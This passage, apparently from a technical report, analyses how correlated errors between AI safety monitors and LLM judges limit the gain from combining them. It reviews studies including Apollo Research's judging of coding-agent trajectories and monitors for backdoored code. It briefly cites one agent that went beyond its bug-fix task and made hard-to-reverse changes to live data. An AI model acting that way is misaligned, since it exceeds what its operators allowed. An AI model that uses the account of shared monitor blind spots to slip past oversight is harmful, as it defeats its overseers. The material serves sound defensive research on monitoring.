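The polychoric correlation treats each ordinal score as a hidden normal variable cut into bands, as in the worked example, and estimates the correlation between the hidden variables. It is useful for comparing monitors with different scales or many ties because it estimates how strongly their scores would correlate without the banding. The estimate depends on the hidden variables being jointly normal, which is hardest to check at the extremes.

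If each item has a graded reference label, such as a true severity from 1 to 10, a developer can subtract each detector's score from the label and correlate the differences, called residuals. This correlation measures how far the two detectors overrate and underrate the same items. It treats the steps of the scale as equal, and errors in the labels inflate it. If an item's label is two points too high, both detectors will appear to have scored it two points too low. If the label and both detectors have independent errors of equal variance, the residuals correlate at 0.5 instead of 0.

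The phi coefficient at the chosen threshold is the measure closest to the decision. For one class, it can be calculated from just the four counts in a table like the one for the stool tests. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) examined it and nine other measures of how differently classifiers err. Their experiments led them to doubt that such measures are much use for building accurate ensembles. One of the nine, the double fault, is the share of items that both classifiers get wrong. Among harmful outputs, this is the share that neither monitor catches at the current thresholds. In an earlier comparison of ten such measures, Shipp and Kuncheva found that only the double fault and a measure of item difficulty tracked the accuracy of some combinations reasonably well.

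Phi can't reach 1 when the two detectors flag different numbers of items. If one detector has a false positive rate of 1% and the other 5%, phi among benign outputs can't exceed 0.44, even if the looser detector repeats every false alarm of the stricter one. It therefore helps to report the raw overlap as well.

### Correlation among the highest scores

Detectors flag only the outputs with the highest scores, while an overall correlation mostly describes the scores below those. The next table assumes that the hidden variables of A and B correlate at 0.5 among benign outputs. Spearman's correlation is then 0.48 regardless of the threshold, but phi changes a great deal with the threshold.

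| FPR of each monitor | Phi among benign outputs | Share of A's false alarms that B also raises | The same share if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 32% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.12 | 13% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 5.4% | 0.1% |

As the threshold rises, phi falls towards zero and the monitors look more independent, but the ratio of shared false alarms to the number expected under independence grows. At an FPR of 0.1%, B repeats A's false alarms 54 times as often as it would by chance. A phi of 0.05 can therefore mean substantial dependence if the FPR is low, and phi values from different thresholds aren't comparable.

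That pattern follows from the normal distributions, and real monitors may behave quite differently. For example, two monitors' scores might be independent on almost all benign outputs, except that both give their top score to crime fiction, which makes up 0.5% of the benign traffic. Their rank correlation among benign outputs is about 0.015, so they look unrelated. But at an FPR of 1%, half of each monitor's false alarms are the same crime stories, and phi is 0.50. The opposite can also happen, with two monitors separating dull outputs from slightly worrying ones in much the same way but giving their highest scores to different outputs.

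Some evidence suggests that confident errors are often shared. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 items that another model had got wrong with high confidence when grading text against written criteria. The language models made the same error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One possible explanation in the paper is that the criterion's wording clearly pointed to one answer but the label gave another. If so, some of the shared errors may be errors in the labels.

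Measuring overlap among the highest scores takes many benign outputs. With 1,000 benign outputs and an FPR of 1% for each detector, the expected number of shared false alarms is 0.1 if A and B are independent and 1.3 if their hidden variables correlate at 0.5. Observing zero or one shared false alarm hardly distinguishes the two cases. With 10,000 outputs, the expected numbers are 1 and 13, which is usually enough to tell them apart. At an FPR of 0.1% and the same correlation of 0.5, it would take about 240,000 benign outputs to expect 13 shared false alarms.

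### Apollo Research's comparison of 16 judges

The most direct evidence on AI monitors comes from *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring*, published by the safety lab Apollo Research in July 2026. Sixteen language models scored 2,904 coding-agent trajectories from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm to an organization). Apollo took real coding sessions, some internal and some from the public collection SWE-chat, and had a language model insert failures into them. The failures were exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, disregarded instructions and broader security problems. Each scoring model received the whole trajectory and a rubric for the relevant kind of failure, but was not told where the failure was or how severe it was meant to be.

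The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference severities. The Sonnet and Opus models, all from Anthropic's Claude family, had pairwise rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93. The closest pair, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, correlated more strongly with each other than any judge did with the reference.

These correlations cover all severities together, so they include the agreement that comes from both judges tracking the true severity. If two judges each correlated with the reference at 0.9 and had independent errors, they would correlate with each other at about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For that correlation to reach 0.93, the parts of their scores that the reference doesn't explain would have to correlate at roughly 0.6.

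Correlations between the detectors' residuals reached 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while Google's Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. In one trajectory, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline and made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference severity was 8, but Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave it 5, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. At a threshold of 7, all three Claude models would have missed it and both GPT models would have caught it. In another trajectory, an agent saved a website token that was public by design, which the reference rated 2. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave it 3, but GPT-5.5 gave it 7 and the small GPT-5.4 Nano gave it 8, so both GPT models would have raised a false alarm at the same threshold.

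Two models can have highly correlated residuals without misreading the same details. Claude models, for example, tended to score conservatively. If two judges both rate severe failures too low, their residuals grow together with severity, even if the rest of their errors are independent. A developer could remove this part of the correlation by adjusting each judge's scale, but errors about particular trajectories would remain.

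Averaging different models consistently beat averaging repeated runs of one model. Averaging repeated runs reduces a model's random variation but not its bias, and the largest models gained little from it. Every best combination of two or three models included models from different families. Opus 4.8 alone had a rank correlation of 0.90. The best pair, GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8, reached 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised this to 0.92. These gains are small, and they are upper bounds because Apollo Research chose the best subsets and scored them on the same data.

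Apollo Research regards the reference labels as the study's main weakness. The labels came from a pipeline of several models that had access to the details of each inserted failure, so a judge does well by agreeing with other models. The researchers refined the pipeline until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand, but they still think it may have systematic biases. Label errors would raise all the residual correlations, but they would not easily explain why the Claude and GPT families stand out and Gemini does not. The contrast between families is therefore probably more reliable than the exact figures.

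The failures are also artificial, and their mix of severities reflects the researchers' choices, so the correlations may differ in ordinary use. Only 45 trajectories had a severity of 10, which leaves little evidence about the top of the scale. The study reports no TPR or FPR because Apollo Research left yes-or-no detection to later work.

### The effective number of detectors

A common way to express shared errors is to ask how many independent detectors would be as informative as the correlated ones. Take k detectors whose errors all have variance σ², and let every pair of errors correlate at ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error:

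variance of the average = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

If m detectors were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

This formula gives k when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so detectors with a correlation of 0.5 can never count as more than two independent ones. For two detectors, the formula becomes 2/(1 + ρ), which is 1.33 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.12 at ρ = 0.78, the highest residual correlation in the Claude family.

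Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They also remarked on how low the upper limits on precision and value tend to be.

### Correlated errors in panels of model judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The phi coefficient of the judges' errors averaged 0.391, which gives

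9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

No number of such judges can provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes. The first five provided 1.96, and the last four added only 0.22.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent errors would have made that rate about 0.02%. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%.

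Pooling doesn't explain this result, because Kohli repeated the calculation for each correct answer separately and got between 1.85 and 2.40 effective votes. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous items, but there were still only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the average phi to 0.456. Running one monitor with two prompts is therefore unlikely to produce independent errors, at least on tasks like this one.

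*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) tested AI judges that choose the better of two answers. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. More capable judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training, their errors correlated at 0.60.

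The studies disagree on whether choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors. Apollo Research found strong family patterns for Claude and GPT. Kohli's same-family pairs were only slightly more correlated than the others, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Gemini models did with each other (0.42 against 0.40). Differences in tasks and measures may account for some of the disagreement, but knowing which companies made two models is clearly a poor substitute for measuring their errors. A difference in capability mattered more in Hossain and colleagues' tests, where the errors of leading models and small open-weight ones correlated at only 0.07.

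*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) reports correlations between 13 open-weight judges that rated answers on numerical scales. Their raw scores had an average correlation of 0.49 on two of the datasets and 0.71 on the third, UltraFeedback. The paper uses the formula to calculate limits of about 2.0 and 1.4 effective judges from these figures. But raw scores also correlate because the answers differ in quality. Perfect judges would have a raw correlation of 1, so the formula would count any number of them as one judge.

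Another calculation in the same paper avoids most of this problem. Acharya and colleagues recorded whether each judge's rating fell within a set distance of the reference, and correlated these yes-or-no results. The average correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.53 on the two datasets, so three judges counted as about 1.5 independent ones. On UltraFeedback this correlation was clearly lower than the 0.71 between raw scores. But GPT-4 wrote the reference ratings for UltraFeedback, so even the lower correlation partly measures agreement with another model.

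### Why the effective number gives no TPR or FPR

The formula assumes that all detectors have errors of the same size, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the average weights all detectors equally. Unequal correlations may change the result very little. In Kohli's data, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, yet a method that doesn't assume they are equal gave 2.16 effective votes instead of 2.18.

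A more basic limitation is that the formula gives only the variance of an average. Calculating a TPR or an FPR also requires the average score in the relevant class, the shape of the distribution near the threshold and the rule that combines the scores. The correlation may also differ between the two classes, in which case each class has its own effective number.

The result also depends on the choice of correlation. In two benign-class examples from above, using Spearman's correlation, the pair with normal hidden variables counts as 1.35 detectors and the pair that flags crime fiction counts as 1.97. Using phi at an FPR of 1% reverses the order, with the first pair counting as 1.79 detectors and the second as 1.34.

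A higher effective number does not guarantee better decisions. The majority vote of Hossain and colleagues' three leading models, which had an effective number of 1.4, was right on 93.3% of pairs. A panel of eleven leading and small models had an effective number of 3.8 but was right on only 91.5%, because the small models were much less accurate. In another experiment, they reversed the correct answers on pairs where judges with a strong bias towards one position had chosen the answer in the other position. As they reversed more answers, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority decisions became less reliable.

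## How correlation changes the gain from a second detector

A developer who knows the within-class correlations and has fixed a combining rule can calculate the TPR and FPR of the combination directly. The calculation is simplest for two equally good detectors and a rule that needs no fitting, such as requiring both flags or averaging the scores. (Unequal detectors usually call for fitted weights.)

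### Requiring both flags, or accepting either

Take one class of outputs, and let the two detectors flag shares p₁ and p₂ of it. Rearranging the formula for phi gives the share that both flag:

P(both) = p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Adding p₁ and p₂ counts the outputs with two flags twice, which gives the share with at least one flag:

P(either) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both).

Suppose each detector has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, and phi is 0.5 in both classes. The share of harmful outputs that both detectors flag is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.72. For benign outputs, the share is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00505. The table shows the results at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

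| Rule | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Both flag, errors independent | 64% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Both flag, phi = 0.5 | 72% | 0.505% | 1.4% |
| Either flags, errors independent | 96% | 1.99% | 0.48% |
| Either flags, phi = 0.5 | 88% | 1.495% | 0.59% |

A developer who assumed independence would expect 100 false alarms per million outputs from the both-flag rule and would get about 5,050.

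Correlation affects the two rules in opposite ways, as Fanshawe and colleagues explain in their review. Under the both-flag rule, positive correlation between the detectors on harmful outputs raises the TPR, and positive correlation on benign outputs raises the FPR. Under the either-flag rule, these correlations lower the same rates.

When harmful outputs are rare, the PPV of the both-flag rule depends almost entirely on the correlation among benign outputs. With a phi of 0.5 among harmful outputs and zero among benign ones, the PPV is 42%. With the two values swapped, it is 1.3%. If errors on harmful outputs are independent, even a benign phi of 0.01 reduces the PPV from 39% to 24%, and a phi of 0.05 reduces it to 10%. At a benign phi of 0.01, the detectors share two false alarms per 10,000 benign outputs, compared with one at a phi of zero. Few developers will have enough data to detect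 that difference, so few can rely on the 39%.

Raising the threshold of one detector also reduces false alarms and doesn't require running a second detector, so the both-flag rule is useful only if it catches more harmful outputs at the same FPR. If scores are normal with equal spread in the two classes, a single detector with a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 1% would still catch 72.4% of harmful outputs at an FPR of 0.505%. The both-flag rule catches 72% at that FPR, so the second detector adds nothing. In this example, the either-flag rule catches 88% at an FPR of 1.495%, while a single detector with its threshold lowered to give the same FPR would catch 84%.

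Requiring both detectors to flag an output can lower the PPV. Fanshawe and colleagues note that this may happen when the correlation is strong and differs between harmful and benign outputs. In the example, it happens if errors on harmful outputs are independent and phi among benign outputs exceeds about 0.8. The second detector then also flags a larger share of the first one's false alarms than of its correct flags.

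In real patients given repeated stool tests, assuming independence would have greatly overstated the benefit of requiring two positive results. The first test was positive for 138 patients, of whom 9 had cancer, a PPV of 6.5%. Both tests were positive for 71 patients, of whom 8 had cancer, so requiring two positives raised the PPV to 11%, compared with about 40% if the errors had been independent within each class. Accepting either positive result added 48 false alarms and found no further cancers. Fanshawe and colleagues had calculated that the either-flag rule would raise sensitivity from 90% to 99% under independence, or to 94.5% with a phi of 0.5. Ten cancers are too few to rule out a gain of that size.

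*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a small AI experiment that required two monitors to both flag an output. One monitor read features of a model's activations and raised some false alarms. The other was a hand-written sentence parser and raised none. Together they had a TPR of 100% and no false alarms, which the paper attributes to their errors being uncorrelated. However, requiring the parser's flag would have removed all of the other monitor's false alarms whatever the correlation. The parser must also have had a TPR of 100% by itself, since the pair can't catch anything that the parser misses, so the combination did no better than the parser alone on that test.

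### Averaging two scores

Averaging uses the size of each score, whereas a flag records only which side of the threshold the score falls on. For monitors A and B, the averaged hidden variable still has mean 0 for benign outputs and 2 for harmful ones. If the within-class correlation is ρ, its variance within each class is (1 + ρ)/2, by the earlier formula for the variance of an average.

Dividing the distance between the class means by the new standard deviation gives

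separation = 2 / √((1 + ρ)/2) = 2 × √(2/(1 + ρ)).

This number replaces the 2 in the single-monitor calculations. The AUC is Φ(separation/√2), and the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is Φ(separation − 3.090).

| Detector | Separation | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 2.00 | 0.921 | 37% | 14% |
| Average, ρ = 0 | 2.83 | 0.977 | 69% | 40% |
| Average, ρ = 0.5 | 2.31 | 0.949 | 49% | 22% |
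| Average, ρ = 0.8 | 2.11 | 0.932 | 41% | 16% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, two independent monitors would catch 26 more of the 100 harmful outputs in the deployment than one monitor does. A correlation of 0.5 reduces this gain to 8, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to between 2 and 3. The PPV rises from 1.4% with one monitor to 3.8% with two independent monitors, 2.1% at a correlation of 0.5, and 1.6% at a correlation of 0.8.

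Averaging the scores of two equally good monitors catches at least as many harmful outputs as any other rule at the same false positive rate, if the scores are normally distributed with equal spreads and the same correlation in both classes. The likelihood ratio then depends only on the sum of the two scores, so ranking outputs by their average score is the same as ranking them by how strongly the scores indicate harm.

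### Average, maximum and minimum

Applying a threshold to the maximum of two scores flags an output when either score reaches the threshold, and applying it to the minimum flags an output only when both do. Radiologists have compared all three rules because a mammogram usually includes two views of each breast, and a computer program can score each view.

Liu, Metz and Jiang (2005), in *Effect of correlation on combining diagnostic information from two images*, found that averaging the two images' scores always gives a higher AUC than using a single image, while taking the maximum or minimum sometimes does. Each of the three rules is best in some situations, but as the correlation rises, the average is best less often and the other two more often. A companion paper, *A theoretical investigation of several methods for combining multiple diagnostic assessments* (2005), adds that the maximum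 and minimum can do worse than a single image.

These results assume that some order-preserving transformation makes the scores normally distributed within each class. They also assume that both images have the same ROC curve, which Liu, Metz and Jiang (2004) state explicitly in the conference version. The result for the average then holds because averaging leaves the class means unchanged and, unless the two scores are perfectly correlated, reduces the spread within each class.

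Monitors A and B meet both assumptions. The table gives their TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, where one monitor alone catches 13.8%.

| Within-class correlation | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.7% | 31.0% | 18.7% |
| 0.5 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| 0.8 | 16.3% | 15.5% | 15.0% |

The average performs best each time, but its advantage nearly disappears as the correlation rises. At high correlations, other features of the scores can therefore determine which rule is best. Liu and colleagues identify one such feature, the ratio of the benign spread to the malignant spread. The maximum can perform best when this ratio is small, and the minimum when it is large.

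Doubling the spread of A's and B's scores on harmful outputs gives some harmful outputs extremely high scores and makes others look entirely benign. At an FPR of 0.1%, the average and the maximum both catch about 45% of harmful outputs if the monitors are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, the maximum catches 39% and the average 35%, because one very high score is now strong evidence of harm and averaging dilutes it with the other score. If benign scores are more widely spread than harmful ones, a low score is stronger evidence that an output is benign than a high score is that it is harmful, which favours the minimum.

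In a mammography study with 54 benign and 42 malignant cases, Liu and colleagues found that the average was best, with an AUC of 0.84, as their theory had predicted. Studies in other fields also treat the average as the safer choice. *DCSO* (2019), a paper on detecting outliers, cites earlier work that found limited gains from averaging and larger but riskier gains from taking the maximum. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging performed most consistently among several ways of combining a probe with a slower monitor, including taking the maximum.

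### Aligning two scales before combining them

Changing a detector's scores without changing their order leaves its ROC curve the same, but it can change the average, maximum and minimum of that detector's scores and another's. McKenzie and colleagues say that their averaging assumes "comparably-scaled" scores. Scores from two prompted monitors often aren't comparably scaled, even when both monitors use a scale from 1 to 10.

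Suppose one monitor scores 1% of benign outputs at 7 or higher and another scores 10% of them that high. If we flag an output when the higher of its two scores is at least 7, the FPR is at least 10%, and nearly all the false alarms come from the second monitor. Averaging has a similar problem if one score runs from 1 to 10 and the other from 0 to 1. The second score can change the average by at most half a point, so it does little more than break ties.

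One remedy is to express each score by how rare it is among benign outputs. A developer runs both monitors on the same large benign sample and finds, for each score, the share of outputs that score at least as high. The developer then replaces the score with the value that the same share of a standard normal distribution exceeds. If 0.5% of benign outputs get 8 or more from the first monitor, an 8 becomes 2.58. If 2% get 6 or more from the second, a 6 becomes 2.05. An output with both scores gets a combined score of 2.31, the average of the two converted values.

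Averaging the percentiles would be simpler, but it compresses differences at the top of the scale, which matters most when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose one output is at the 99.99th percentile of benign outputs on monitor A and the 90th on monitor B, and another is at the 95.5th on both. The second output has the higher average percentile, 95.5 against 95.0. On the normal scale, the first has the higher average, 2.50 against 1.70. If A and B are independent within each class, the first output's likelihood ratio is about 400 and the second's is 16, so the normal scale ranks them correctly.

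Aligning the detectors' scores takes thousands of benign outputs, because we have to estimate the score that only one in a thousand of them reaches. Alignment matches the detectors only on benign outputs, so one may still be much better than the other at separating harmful outputs from benign ones. It also can't distinguish between outputs that a detector has given the same score.

Combining two ordinal scores can break some of those ties, but correlation limits how much this helps. Hanley and McNeil's CT reader gave the top rating to 3.4% of normal images, too many for a hospital with a 1% limit on false positives. Suppose a second reader had the same error rates. If the two readers' errors were independent, both would give the top rating to 0.12% of normal images and 42% of abnormal ones, so flagging only those images would meet the limit. If phi were 0.5 in both classes, the figures would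 be 1.8% and 53%, and the FPR would exceed the limit.

### When correlation helps

So far, lower correlation has mostly meant a larger gain, but this need not hold when the correlation differs between the classes. Bansal and Pepe (2013), in *When does combining markers improve classification performance*, questioned the common practice of looking for markers that perform well alone and are uncorrelated with the existing one. (A marker is a measurement, such as the level of a protein in the blood, that helps to detect a disease.)

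In their working-paper version, Bansal and Pepe (2011) model a first marker on CA-125, a blood test for ovarian cancer. Two years before symptoms appear, its AUC is about 0.7, and it detects 18.3% of cancers at an FPR of 5%. Adding an uncorrelated marker with an AUC of 0.6 raises detection only to 20.6%, and adding an uncorrelated marker as good as the first raises it to 27.6%. If the equally good marker instead correlates with the first at 0.6 among patients with cancer, and not at all among healthy people, the best rule for combining the two detects 34.9%. At a correlation of 0.8, it detects 40.0%.

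A rough example with yes-or-no flags shows where the extra information comes from. Suppose two detectors each flag 20% of harmful outputs and 5% of benign ones, and their errors on benign outputs are independent. The table shows the number of flags among 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign outputs.

| Flags | Benign | Harmful, independent | Harmful, phi = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 2.5 | 40 | 168 |
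| Exactly one | 95 | 320 | 64 |
| Neither | 902.5 | 640 | 768 |

Two flags are 16 times as common among harmful outputs as among benign ones if the detectors are independent, and 67 times as common if phi among harmful outputs is 0.8. Each detector's individual performance is the same in both cases. With the higher correlation, two flags are strong evidence of harm because benign outputs rarely receive both. A flag from only one detector becomes weak evidence of harmlessness, because this result is more common among benign outputs than harmful ones.

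Bansal and Pepe think this pattern is likely for many pairs of markers, because both markers may rise as a disease becomes more extensive. Monitors could show a similar pattern if both give higher scores to more severe harm. But monitors may also share false alarms, for example by both giving high scores to harmless crime fiction, and the gain from adding the second monitor then shrinks or disappears.

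The next table varies the two correlations between monitors A and B separately. It again gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%; one monitor alone has a TPR of 13.8%.

| Correlation among benign | Correlation among harmful | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.7% | 31.0% | 18.7% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 42.3% | 45.5% | 14.2% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 9.4% | 5.4% | 19.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 16.3% | 15.5% | 15.0% |

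If the monitors share false alarms but not misses, averaging their scores does worse than using a single monitor at this FPR. The AUC still rises, from 0.921 to 0.954, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' result. The shared false alarms keep the threshold high, and fewer harmful outputs reach it when their independent scores are averaged. Taking the maximum is the best of the three rules here, because one monitor often catches what the other misses.

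Disagreement is informative in that case too, because benign outputs get similar scores from both monitors but harmful ones often do not. A rule that flagged the outputs with the largest difference between the two scores, regardless of how high the scores were, would catch 14.1% of harmful outputs at an FPR of 0.1%, slightly more than monitor A alone. The rule would need to be checked on real outputs before use, since it depends on the benign scores staying close together even in the extreme tail.

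Bansal and Pepe found that simple weighted sums of two markers can miss much of the available gain when the correlation between the markers differs between patients and healthy people. The sums performed relatively poorly when the correlation was zero among healthy people and above 0.5 among patients. If the second marker was useless on its own, they did worse than the first marker alone.

They also modelled markers that each detect a different subtype of a disease, as two monitors might each specialize in one kind of harm. In one case, each marker worked for 15% of patients and again detected 18.3% of cancers at an FPR of 5%. The best rule for combining the two markers detected 29% of cancers, and a weighted sum detected 24%. The best rule adds exponentials of the two scores, so the higher score dominates, much as it does when taking the maximum.

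### Testing the advice to pick the least correlated detector

The advice works when the two candidates are equally accurate and each one's correlation with the first detector is the same in both classes. Otherwise it can fail. In a test set that is half harmful, the pairs in the second and third rows of the last table both have a pooled correlation of 0.7, but averaging the scores catches 42% of harmful outputs with one pair and 9% with the other. The pair that is independent within each class has a lower pooled correlation, 0.5, yet it catches fewer harmful outputs than the second-row pair under both the average and the minimum.

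The correlation between the detectors' scores on harmful outputs alone is also a poor guide to the gain from a second detector. When their scores on benign outputs are uncorrelated, raising the correlation on harmful outputs from 0 to 0.8 increases the average score's TPR slightly at an FPR of 0.1%, from 40% to 42%, but lowers it from 94% to 88% at an FPR of 10%. At a low FPR, the correlation on benign outputs matters far more, particularly on those with the highest scores.

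Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, tested the advice on 24 open-weight models used as monitors to detect deliberate backdoors in short programs. Of the test programs, 172 had a backdoor and 1,203 did not. Jha measured performance by the area under the ROC curve up to an FPR of 10%, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0.05 and perfect detection scores 1. For each of the 276 pairs, Jha averaged the two monitors' scores and compared the performance of the average with that of the better monitor.

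The correlation between two monitors on the backdoored programs had almost no relationship with the gain from combining them (a rank correlation of 0.05). Jha split the correlation between monitors into a part that came from some backdoors being easier for every monitor to find and the remaining correlation between errors. The first part was associated with smaller gains (−0.25) and the second with larger ones (0.26), so they nearly cancelled out. Jha offers no causal explanation for these opposite associations, and choosing monitors by the second part alone didn't help.

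Choosing detectors for low correlation also tends to select bad ones, because a detector that scores outputs at random is uncorrelated with every other detector. Jha chose groups of three detectors by a formula that rewarded accuracy and penalized correlation, then tested them on backdoors written by other models. The groups scored 0.723 with no correlation penalty or a modest one, 0.440 with a heavy penalty, and 0.068, barely better than guessing, when chosen for low correlation alone. The best single detector, chosen by its accuracy on separate data, scored 0.733.

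The monitors in Jha's pool ranged from near chance to 0.803, so most pairs combined unequal members with equal weights. On average, a pair did worse than its better member. This doesn't contradict the formula, which assumes equally good monitors. An earlier study by Koran and colleagues, whose programs Jha reused, found that 94.6% of its diverse groups of five monitors beat a single call to a stronger model at about the same cost. That study compared every group with one fixed monitor, which is easier to beat than the best member of each group.

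Evidence from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic is more favourable to the advice. They averaged the scores of pairs of classifiers, setting each combination to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. A probe combined with a small language-model classifier missed fewer harmful replies than either alone, and equal weights were close to the best possible. Combining the small classifier with an even smaller one gave only a modest improvement. The small classifier's scores had a lower rank correlation with the probe's scores than with those of the even smaller classifier.

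That comparison can't separate the effect of low correlation from the effect of accuracy, because the probe was also a better detector than the smaller classifier. The team measured correlation on attempts to obtain harmful replies, so we can't tell how many false alarms each pair shared on ordinary chats. They also chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to score it, which makes all the combinations look somewhat better than they are.

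## Fitting weights and arranging detectors in two stages

The average, the minimum and the maximum each do best under some correlations and badly under others. Flagging the outputs whose pairs of scores have the highest likelihood ratios does at least as well as all three in every case, but those ratios are hard to estimate from a small number of harmful examples.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

Let f₁(a, b) be the share of harmful outputs that get score a from one detector and score b from the other, and let f₀(a, b) be the same share for benign outputs. The likelihood ratio of the pair of scores is f₁(a, b) / f₀(a, b). In *Combining several screening tests*, McIntosh and Pepe (2002) used the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about hypothesis tests, to show that ranking items by this ratio gives the highest possible ROC curve at every point.

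The proof is short. Let rule R flag every pair whose ratio is at least c, and let S be any other rule whose FPR is no higher than R's. Pairs that both rules flag add equally to both TPRs, so only the disagreements matter. Every pair that R alone flags has f₁ ≥ c × f₀, and every pair that S alone flags has f₁ < c × f₀. Adding these up over all the disagreements gives

TPR of R − TPR of S ≥ c × (FPR of R − FPR of S) ≥ 0.

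No rule can therefore catch more harmful outputs than R without raising more false alarms.

The proof holds however the two scores are correlated. Correlation changes f₁ and f₀, and therefore which pairs of scores have high ratios, but ranking by the ratio is still the best rule. This applies both to the equally good monitors for which plain averaging was best and to those whose disagreement was a sign of harm.

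Ranking outputs by the probability of harm given both scores, which McIntosh and Pepe call the risk score, gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood ratio, because the odds of harm are the likelihood ratio times the prevalence odds, which are the same for every output. A developer can therefore learn the ranking from a test set that is half harmful, provided that the scores within each class are distributed as they are in deployment. The probabilities don't carry over. A pair of scores that means a 99% chance of harm in the test set means only about a 1% chance where one output in 10,000 is harmful.

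### A table with one hundred cells

With ordinal scores, f₁ and f₀ are tables of counts divided by their totals. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives such a table for two medical tests with three levels each, with nine cells for patients with the disease and nine for patients without it. Two monitors that score from 1 to 10 need 100 cells for each class.

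Few developers have enough harmful examples to fill every cell of the table. Even in the most favourable case, where a harmful output is equally likely to fall in any cell, a sample of 50 harmful outputs would leave about 61 cells without a harmful example, and a sample of 100 about 37. Real scores cluster, so more cells would be empty.

Benign examples are plentiful overall, but few fall near the decision boundary. If a rule has an FPR of 0.1%, all the cells it flags together contain about ten of every 10,000 benign outputs.

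Ratios from such a table can be absurd. Suppose the cell for scores of 9 and 8 holds one harmful output and no benign ones, while the cell for 9 and 9 holds one benign output and no harmful ones. The first ratio is infinite and the second is zero, so the rule would always flag the lower pair of scores and never flag the higher pair.

### Replacing the table with something simpler

Logistic regression assumes that the log of the odds of harm is a weighted sum of the scores:

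log odds of harm = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b.

This method estimates three numbers instead of the 198 free ones in the two tables, so every example helps to estimate the weights. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* uses it to combine a radiologist's five-point ratings of MRI and CT scans for lung cancer. McIntosh and Pepe's result justifies the method, at least in large samples.

Meisner, Carone and colleagues (2019) explain in *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* that the best weighted sum beats every other rule, including nonlinear ones, if the scores are normal within each class and have the same variances and correlation in both classes. If the correlation differs between the classes, the likelihood ratio is no longer a function of a weighted sum.

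If the logistic model is wrong, its weights can perform badly at the FPR that matters, because logistic regression fits all the examples and most of them are far from the threshold. Meisner and colleagues constructed an example with three skewed markers, fitted the weights on 400 patients and 400 healthy people, and tested them on 10,000 of each. At an FPR of 20%, the logistic combination had a TPR of 18%, slightly worse than flagging people at random. Weights chosen to maximize the AUC gave 24%, and weights chosen to maximize the TPR at that FPR gave 34%. One of the three markers was pure noise with a very wide spread, so the example shows a possible failure rather than a typical one. Maximizing the TPR directly is also harder at an FPR of 0.1%, because only a handful of benign examples lie near the threshold.

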